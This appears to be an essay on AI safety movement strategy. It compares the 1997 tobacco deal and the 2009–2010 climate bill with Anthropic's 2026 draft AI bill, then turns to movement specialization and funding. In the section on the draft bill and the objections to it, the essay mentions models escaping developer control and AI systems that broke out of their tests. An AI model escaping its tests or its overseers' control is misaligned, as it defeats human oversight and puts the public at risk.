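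Smoking among high school students fell 40 percent, from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 21.9 percent in 2003, without any penalties for the companies. By 2009 the drop had reached 46 percent, still short of the June deal's ten-year target, though the deal used a different measure. Once the FDA had authority, it acted slowly and never finished a ban on menthol cigarettes, for example, so getting the same authority in 1998 might have saved fewer lives than its supporters hoped.

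The critics were probably right to reject the June deal as written, because the lawsuits were worth more than they seemed and the limits on the FDA were severe. Their refusal to accept any limit on damages is harder to defend. Under the Senate's limit, people could still have sued, and in return the movement would have gotten a price increase and regulation that the state settlement did not include. The movement may have lost a real chance at that bargain because of its split, but the companies' withdrawal contributed more to the bargain's failure.

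### The climate partnership and the bill of 2010

In the climate case, environmentalists approached industry first. The US Climate Action Partnership began in January 2007 with ten companies, including General Electric and Duke Energy, and four environmental organizations, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Its members wanted a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The environmental groups expected business support to win enough Republican votes to pass it.

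The House passed a bill based largely on the partnership's plan in June 2009, by 219 to 212. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020, and 83 percent below by 2050. To win support, its sponsors agreed to give away about 85 percent of the permits at first instead of selling them. The bill would also have suspended state cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 and removed some of the Environmental Protection Agency's power over greenhouse gases. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed it as too weak, and the National Wildlife Federation had already left the partnership over its plan. Three companies, including BP, left in February 2010. That July the Senate's Democratic leaders gave up without holding a vote.

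Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013), her study of the failure, that the environmental groups had prepared for the Republican Party of a few years earlier. By 2009, conservative activists were threatening to defeat Republicans who compromised on climate, and a chief executive's endorsement couldn't protect a senator from his voters. The partnership had no comparable network in the states to push back. She contrasted it with the campaign for health care reform, which combined bargaining in Washington with organizers across the country. For the next attempt, she recommended paying the money from permits back to citizens in equal shares, so that they would have a reason to defend the law.

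The climate writer Joe Romm replied that Skocpol let President Obama off too lightly. Obama put health care first and never pressed the Senate hard on climate. The recession also made any rise in energy prices harder to sell, and Democrats from coal and oil states had their own reasons to resist. The health care comparison is imperfect too, since that law depended on deals with drug companies and won no Republican votes in the end. Skocpol's criticism is still convincing on one point, which is that the environmental groups had no second plan for winning votes after business support failed to bring in Republicans.

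The split among environmentalists probably mattered much less than the one over tobacco. The senators whose votes the climate bill lacked thought it went too far, so Greenpeace's support would hardly have won them over.

Without the bill, the states and the Environmental Protection Agency kept their powers, but these proved less useful than the tobacco lawsuits had been. California started its own permit market. The agency issued its main rule for power plants in 2015, but the Supreme Court blocked it the next year and narrowed the agency's authority in 2022. American emissions had fallen by about an eighth by 2019, mainly because gas replaced coal and renewable power got cheaper, and the pandemic then brought them below the bill's 2020 target. The greater loss was the bill's long-term limit on emissions, which would have kept tightening after the easy cuts had been made.

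### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic asked for binding regulation in June 2026, when it published its Advanced AI Framework. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines that rose with a company's revenue. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

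The draft that Politico published on October 16 was narrower. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) adds that a suspension would initially last 45 days and that outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. The 37-page text was unfinished, with some penalties left blank.

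The draft would also have overridden state laws on safety disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation, but not those on child safety and civil rights. This preemption helps companies by replacing many sets of rules with one, but safety groups lose the chance to win state laws when they can't win federal ones.

### Why safety groups objected

Safety groups mostly compared the draft with a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

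The FRONTIER Act would also override the main state laws on advanced AI, so the argument was largely about what the public would get in exchange. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the act sets requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected such evaluators to compete by offering AI companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft let a company pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator might still be lenient in order to be hired again.

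Hashim's other main complaint was about the draft's rules for blocking a model. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth organization, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

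The draft would also have been hard to strengthen later. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress. That is a serious weakness in a law about a technology that changes every few months. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

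The rival bill was itself a disputed compromise. In June, a safety group said that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, safety advocates were judging Anthropic's bill against the one that grew out of that draft. Several AI systems had broken out of their tests that summer, which made a stronger law seem possible and a weak one harder to accept.

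### Anthropic's response

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned the company's framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the override of state laws so that states could do things such as set standards for evaluators. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which came from California law.

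Cimino defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it. He compared this role to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can stop a dangerous workplace practice without first hearing from the employer, and that a model that might escape human control calls for at least as much speed. He would let the government stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He acknowledged the danger of abuse and said the government already stops models in practice, but without proper rules, citing Anthropic's Fable 5. A short emergency suspension followed by a prompt hearing would address much of both concerns.

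Cimino also gave a political reason for the override: some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere else. That is probably true, and it is why the FRONTIER Act also contains an override. But the rest of the bill then matters more, because safety groups can trade away the state laws only once.

### Developments since October

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a stronger position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI systems, and government control over the pace of development. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, sums up the rules under discussion as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would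 let states set stricter rules, so if Anthropic now supports one, it has dropped the most disputed part of its draft.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. The social movement scholar Dave Karpf had already asked why the company winning the race should decide how to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

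On December 7 Amodei responded to a complaint from Bullock that Anthropic's actions on legislation did not match its words. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) reports that he took responsibility for the mistakes of presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and writing the override too broadly. He said he hadn't read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he said the team had gone beyond its task.

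This is hard to reconcile with the company's position in October, when a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Amodei may well be right about how much effort went into the draft. But a legislator who receives 37 pages of legal text from a leading AI company will reasonably treat it as what the company is willing to accept, and later negotiations may start from there.

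The dispute in Washington did not end cooperation between Anthropic and safety groups elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic, Encode and another safety group, Secure AI Project, have all supported an AI safety measure in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to its wording. Amodei says Anthropic has also pushed for laws stronger than California's in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana.

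Congress is not close to passing a federal AI law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so the terms on offer may change again.

### What to compare before accepting

A group deciding whether to accept a bill should start with what will probably happen if it refuses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it scores laws from 0 to 10 by how much they reduce the danger. Present law scores 2, and the bill on offer scores 5 but overrides state laws. The group estimates that refusing would leave a 30 percent chance of a later bill that scores 8.

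If nothing else would change, refusing is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, so the group should accept. But if the states would otherwise pass laws that raise the score to 4, refusing is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, and the group should hold out. People who agree about the bill's merits can therefore still disagree about whether to support it, and they would do better to argue about what the states will do than to accuse each other of selling out.

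Groups can easily misjudge what they would get without a compromise. Opponents of the June 1997 deal were right to expect a lot from the lawsuits, but any who relied on the FDA's existing powers were let down when a court rejected those powers three years later. Environmentalists had the same experience with the Environmental Protection Agency. State AI laws may be just as vulnerable, since Congress or the courts could overturn them without giving safety groups anything in return.

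The group should also check who can use the bill's powers and what they have to prove. A power to block models does little good if the government must show that a disaster is imminent and its only inside information comes from an evaluator the company chose. The break-in at Hugging Face, though alarming, killed nobody and would probably have fallen below the draft's threshold. One way to test a bill is to go through recent incidents and ask what each official could have done under it, and by what date.

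How long each side's concessions last also matters. A permanent override of state laws in exchange for rules that the next administration can ignore is a bad trade, even if the rules look strong. An override that expires after three years, like the one in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, is a much smaller concession because the states can act again if the federal law works poorly. A clause that restored state powers if the government missed its deadlines for setting standards would also make the concession much smaller.

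The tobacco companies mainly wanted protection from lawsuits by people they had already harmed. Cimino says Anthropic's draft preserves liability under state common law, which makes it less generous to industry on liability than the June 1997 deal. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for regulation if the harm is a catastrophe. They are much more useful to people whom AI harms now, and a safety group that gave up the right to sue in a compromise would lose those people as allies.

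Finally, the group should ask whether the other side can keep its side of a deal. The largest tobacco companies negotiated together in 1997 and withdrew within a year. Anthropic's support for a bill does not commit OpenAI, Google or Meta, so a concession made to win that support may have to be enlarged to win theirs. Safety groups could reduce that risk by telling one another when a company approaches them, and by treating any concession as an offer that lapses if the bill changes.

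## Funding and specialization among organizations

Safety groups that warn one another about a company's offers also compete for money, members and recognition. A foundation that pays for one group's lobbyist may turn down another group's request, and volunteers who give time to one group have less for another. If a legislative committee invites only one witness to speak for people worried about AI, the other groups don't get to testify.

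Specialization can reduce competition between organizations. A group that tests AI models and a group that organizes marches need different staff and can apply for different grants. But a specialized group depends on donors and members continuing to want its one kind of work.

### Specialization and survival

Zald and John McCarthy compared a movement's organizations to companies in an industry and called their specialization "product differentiation". In a standard example, a few large brewers sell similar beer to everyone, so small brewers can survive by selling to drinkers with unusual tastes. Similarly, a large environmental group with broad appeal may leave room for a small one that works on a single river.

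Soule and King's *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries* (2008) tested this idea on the American peace, women's and environmental movements. According to AcaWiki's summary, they used New York Times reports of protests from 1960 to 1986 and studied groups active in New York State. They measured how narrow each group's goals and tactics were and whether the group survived. They also measured how far a few groups dominated each movement, using the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each group's share of the total. Ten equal groups would give 0.1, while one group with 80 percent and ten with 2 percent each would give about 0.64.

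Groups facing more competition had narrower goals and tactics, as the theory predicts. But specialized groups were less likely to survive, except in movements that a few organizations dominated. Competition may therefore push a group towards a strategy that endangers it. For example, a group that opposes only one weapon has little left to do once the government cancels that weapon.

This finding is about whether groups survived, not what they achieved, and a group may close because it achieved its goals. The sample also excludes groups that never protested, so it would leave out most AI safety research institutes.

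Soule and King's exception concerns dominant organizations, so it does not imply that specialists in AI safety are secure because a few donors dominate the field's funding. Fifty small institutes with the same donor may all have to close if that donor withdraws its support.

### Variety in the civil rights movement

In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo (2007) studied whether a movement benefits when its organizations differ. Their data covered 292 national Black organizations active between 1955 and 1988, which pursued 23 kinds of goals and used 51 kinds of tactics. They measured variety as the probability that two randomly chosen organizations differed. It would be 0 if every organization had the same goal, and 0.5 if they divided equally between two goals.

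They compared each year's variety with two results in the following year, the number of civil rights protests and the federal budget of the Commission on Civil Rights, which investigates complaints and reviews federal policy. The table shows the coefficients for a rise of 0.001 in variety, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Protests | Commission's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of goals | +0.067 (0.023) | −0.001 (0.004) |
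| Variety of tactics | +0.019 (0.048) | +0.057 (0.016) |

Greater variety in goals was followed by more protests, and greater variety in tactics was followed by a larger budget. The other two estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A rise of 0.01 in the variety of goals went with about twice as many protests, although 0.01 may have been a large change on this scale. Olzak and Ryo suggest that new goals attract new participants, while policymakers respond more to a mixture of protest, lobbying and other activities.

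This is compatible with Piazza and Wang's finding that antinuclear protests did better with fewer claims, because a movement can have many goals even if each protest has only one.

The evidence is thin, however. Olzak and Ryo had only 32 yearly observations for the budget and 11 explanatory variables in the full model, so a few unusual years could have changed the results. The budget is also a modest outcome, because the commission can't enforce civil rights law.

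Olzak and Ryo also found that the variety of tactics and goals grew as organizations joined the movement, peaking at 108 organizations for tactics and 127 for goals. They attribute these peaks to competition. The numbers aren't a limit for AI safety groups, since they reflect the money and members available to Black organizations at the time.

### Cooperation between specialists in Chicago

In *Niche Activism*, Levitsky (2007) asked how specialists see one another. In 2000 she interviewed 31 founders and leaders from 15 gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organizations in Chicago. The groups specialized in legal and legislative advocacy, protest, services or cultural work. Most interviewees thought each group should do one thing well and rely on others for the rest.

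The groups helped one another. Lambda Legal, which brought lawsuits, advised an education group on school policies, which in turn told school officials about the legal consequences of Lambda's victories. Rick Garcia of Equality Illinois, a lobbying group, once told the protest group Queer Nation that county officials were making contradictory promises about an antidiscrimination law. Protesters threw waffles at a board meeting while Garcia sat in the room in a suit. The board's president then called him in to discuss how to move forward.

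Levitsky found the most cooperation among groups of the same type, although competition theory predicts that similar groups cooperate least. Three organizations that did similar legal work shared advice and sometimes cases, and their lawyers met colleagues from across the country twice a year.

Specialization didn't end disagreement. Activists of colour said the large advocacy groups neglected issues such as racial discrimination, but still valued those groups' lawyers. Lambda, for example, had helped Black gay and lesbian Chicagoans sue for the right to march in one of the country's largest African American parades.

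Levitsky measured cooperation and a shared sense of purpose, not changes in policy. She also chose groups that were well known for a particular kind of work, so she probably missed some that had failed to find a role. Her study shows that specialists can cooperate despite serious disagreements, but not how often they do.

AI safety groups could copy the lawyers' regular meetings at little cost. Policy staff from rival groups could meet twice a year to compare bills and decide who will work on each. This would be harder if their main donor expected each group to prove it was better than the others.

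### Foundation grants to civil rights groups

Donors can affect a movement's priorities by choosing which groups grow. In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper records of civil rights protests with records of grants. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, summarizes their findings. Outside money followed the protests, so foundations did not start the movement. Most of the money went to moderate groups, especially after the mid-1960s, which fits Haines's finding that moderate groups' income rose as others became more militant.

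Jenkins and Eckert concluded that donors' money steered organizations in a more moderate direction. But donors knowingly gave some of it to militant groups, apparently to support them, and the grants did not seem to distract the movement from Black Power. Funding fell after 1973, when there was less disruption. Moderates may therefore lose funding when radicals stop protesting.

The Ford Foundation funded dozens of civil rights groups, but its largest grants by far went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. One Ford officer favoured "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street". Ford also supported the more militant Congress of Racial Equality (CORE). HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) reports the historian Karen Ferguson's finding that Ford and CORE shared some moderate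 liberal aims. If so, Ford could work with CORE without first changing the group's views.

### Did donors change groups or choose them?

A donor who prefers moderate groups can make a movement more moderate without changing anyone's views. Suppose a movement has ten moderate and ten radical staff. If a foundation pays moderate groups to hire twenty more people, moderates go from half the staff to three-quarters. Outsiders will now mostly hear from moderates, even though nobody has given in to pressure.

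The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that donors sometimes change a group's priorities, a process she calls "movement capture". Her main case is the NAACP, which received money from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement* summarizes her finding that this money moved the NAACP's focus from lynching to education.

The donors may not explain all of the change, because lynchings were also becoming less common in this period and the NAACP continued to lobby for a federal law against them in the 1930s. The donors' preference wasn't obviously a mistake, since the NAACP's legal campaign over education led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. But people who faced lynching had reason to object if donors had more influence than they did over the NAACP's priorities.

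The California farmworkers' movement is a more mixed case. *Philanthropy Is Once Again Undermining Racial Justice Movements*, an opinion piece Francis co-wrote, says the movement's founders at first relied on members' dues and refused outside money. Its leader, Cesar Chavez, later approached foundations, partly because he feared that grants to moderate rivals would weaken the movement's agenda. According to the piece, the grants he received drew the movement away from organizing farmworkers and towards educational services.

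Money can also change a group even when the donor doesn't intend it to. Suzanne Staggenborg studied American abortion-rights organizations and found that professional staff tended to introduce formal rules and prefer conventional tactics. A protest group that receives a large grant and hires ten people may become more cautious because it now has a payroll to meet.

To tell whether donors influence a group's work or select groups for work they already do, a researcher could compare a group's work before and after its first grant, and compare it with similar groups that applied and got nothing. If the funded group had already changed two years before the grant, the donor probably chose it for that reason. But a group may change before it applies because it knows what donors like, and the researcher would then mistake influence for selection.

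### Large and grassroots environmental groups

Environmental donors have favoured large, established organizations for decades. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) examined grants from 1961 to 2000. Foundations favoured older groups, those that avoided protest and those with conservative mainstream views of the environment. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients. Alternative approaches, especially environmental justice, received a little over 5 percent in 2000.

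More recent figures are similar. Dorceta Taylor and Molly Blondell studied more than 30,000 grants, worth nearly $4.9 billion, that 220 foundations made between 2015 and 2017. According to Inside Philanthropy's *New Study Underscores Longstanding, Persistent Biases in Green Grantmaking*, organizations with revenues of at least $20 million received more than half of the money, and those with less than $1 million received under 4 percent. An earlier report, described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Environmental Grant Makers Favor Large Nonprofits, Study Finds* (2012), found that only 11 percent of environmental grant money supported grassroots advocacy and organizing.

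Large organizations do more work and would receive most of the money even if grants were proportional to size, so these shares don't prove bias on their own. The preference for groups that avoid protest is harder to explain by size, though some protest groups may not want foundation money. These studies can't show whether a different division of the money would have produced better environmental laws.

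### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund, a platform that connects donors with projects, reports that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants in 2025, worth $324.3 million, almost as much as the organization had given the field up to 2023. The fund lists another 75 grants, worth $240.6 million, for part of 2026.

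These totals are too low because the public database leaves out some large grants. One is a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution, announced in July 2026. Another gives Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, so the $36 million that Stan reported may be roughly one year's share.

There seems to be no public breakdown of the field's funding across technical research, policy, campaigning and present harms. The best partial figure comes from Coefficient Giving, which says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. That is more than its database shows for the entire AI fund, so these activities probably received most of its AI money. Policy work gets some of the rest. Campaign groups appear to get very little, as Gates argues, and groups working on present harms mostly have other donors, such as the Ford Foundation.

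*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts notable events in the field instead of dollars. Technical safety made up about 60 percent of them in 2024–2026, while work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent in 2005–2013 to 6 percent. This fits a field that mostly does technical research, but events vary in cost, so the percentages are a poor guide to spending.

The division could change quickly. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, the co-founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report by James Pollard, and the company's 5 percent pledge would be worth $75 billion. Much of this will go to other causes, such as global health. But if the founders gave 1 percent of the $112 billion to AI safety, that would be more than three times what Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists for 2025.

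### Which disputes people may avoid

Civil rights activists had organized protests before most foundation money arrived. AI safety received money from wealthy donors almost from the beginning, so it is especially hard to tell whether donors changed the field or chose people who already agreed with them.

Donors and AI companies have also long had close ties. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to what became MIRI, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. So did Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* ranked second among AI safety funders in 2023.

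These ties probably affect some disputes more than others. A researcher can criticize a technical method without threatening any donor's wealth or past decisions. It is riskier to argue that nobody should work at Anthropic, or that its founding made AI more dangerous, if the researcher's next grant may come from an Anthropic employee. Researchers can see this risk without being warned, so an absence of threats would not show that they speak freely.

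Encode and LawAI criticized Anthropic's draft bill within days, which is also evidence against widespread silence. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, report that OpenAI employees' political donations aligned with Anthropic's side instead of their own company's leadership. Because people at AI companies don't all share their leaders' views, new donors from several companies could widen the range of views that get funding.

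But most of the Anthropic money hasn't arrived yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so researchers could run a better test than the civil rights historians could. They could record what safety groups say now about Anthropic, a pause and state laws, then in 2029 compare the groups that received Anthropic money with similar groups that did not. If only the funded groups had become less critical, that would be fairly good evidence of influence.

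According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research instead of through applications. Its specialist staff may notice good work by researchers who are too busy to apply for funding. But only 43 of its grantmaking staff work on AI-focused teams, so a campaign that they misunderstand or dislike may have few other sources of funding.

A group could protect its independence by limiting how much it takes from one donor, but this can be expensive. A group that gets $2 million from one donor and $500,000 from everyone else would have to refuse $1.5 million if it capped each donor's share at half its budget. A grant that lasts several years would cost the group less and would let it criticize the donor's friends without risking next month's salaries.

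### Dividing a budget under uncertainty

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder has $14 million for research, policy work and campaigning. Each has diminishing returns, because the funder supports the best projects first. Spending $1 million on research yields 3 points on average, $4 million yields 6, and $9 million yields 9. For the same money, policy work yields two-thirds as many points as research, and campaigning yields one-third. If R, P and C are the three budgets in millions of dollars, the total is 3√R + 2√P + √C.

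These are averages of very uncertain estimates. Campaigning, for instance, is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice its average. A funder who cares only about the expected total can still use the averages to plan. If the three kinds of work don't affect one another, the best budget is $9 million for research, $4 million for policy and $1 million for campaigning, which scores 14 points.

But each kind of work may make the others more valuable. Research can give lobbyists something specific to ask for, and protest can give officials a reason to meet with lobbyists. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that each pair of these kinds of work earns a bonus equal to half the square root of the product of its two budgets. With $9 million for research and $4 million for policy, that pair's bonus would be half of √36, or 3 points.

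| Research / policy / campaigning ($ million) | No bonuses | With bonuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 0 / 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 9 / 4 / 1 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 16.8 |
| 7 / 5 / 2 | 13.8 | 20.2 | 17.0 |
| Equal thirds | 13.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 |

The chance of a bonus makes it worth moving some money from research to the other two. The three mixed budgets have similar averages, so the funder loses little by getting the exact split wrong. It loses much more by spending everything on research, although diminishing returns account for part of that gap.

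The answer changes if the activities harm one another. If each pair of activities lost as many points as it gains in the example, the 9/4/1 budget would score 8.5, and spending everything on research would beat every mixed budget in the table. So whether campaigning helps or hurts the other work matters more than whether it should get $1 million or $2 million.

A specialized group has little reason to count the benefits its work brings to other groups if its donor judges it only on its own results. For example, a protest group that helps a lobbyist get a meeting may have nothing to report, while the lobbyist reports a success. A large donor that funds both can take this help into account, which is an advantage of having one big funder.

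Finding out what works is also valuable in this example. Without any bonuses, a funder that knew in advance whether campaigning was worthless or worth double could expect about 14.5 points instead of 14. It could spend up to about $870,000 of its $14 million on finding out and still expect at least 14 points.

A real study would not settle the question so completely, but it could cost much less. On Manifund, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to study how to turn public concern about AI into action. It planned to test messages on about 1,600 people, compare past campaigns about technology, and interview 20 to 30 campaigners and funders. That is about 3 percent of the average grant that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists for 2025.
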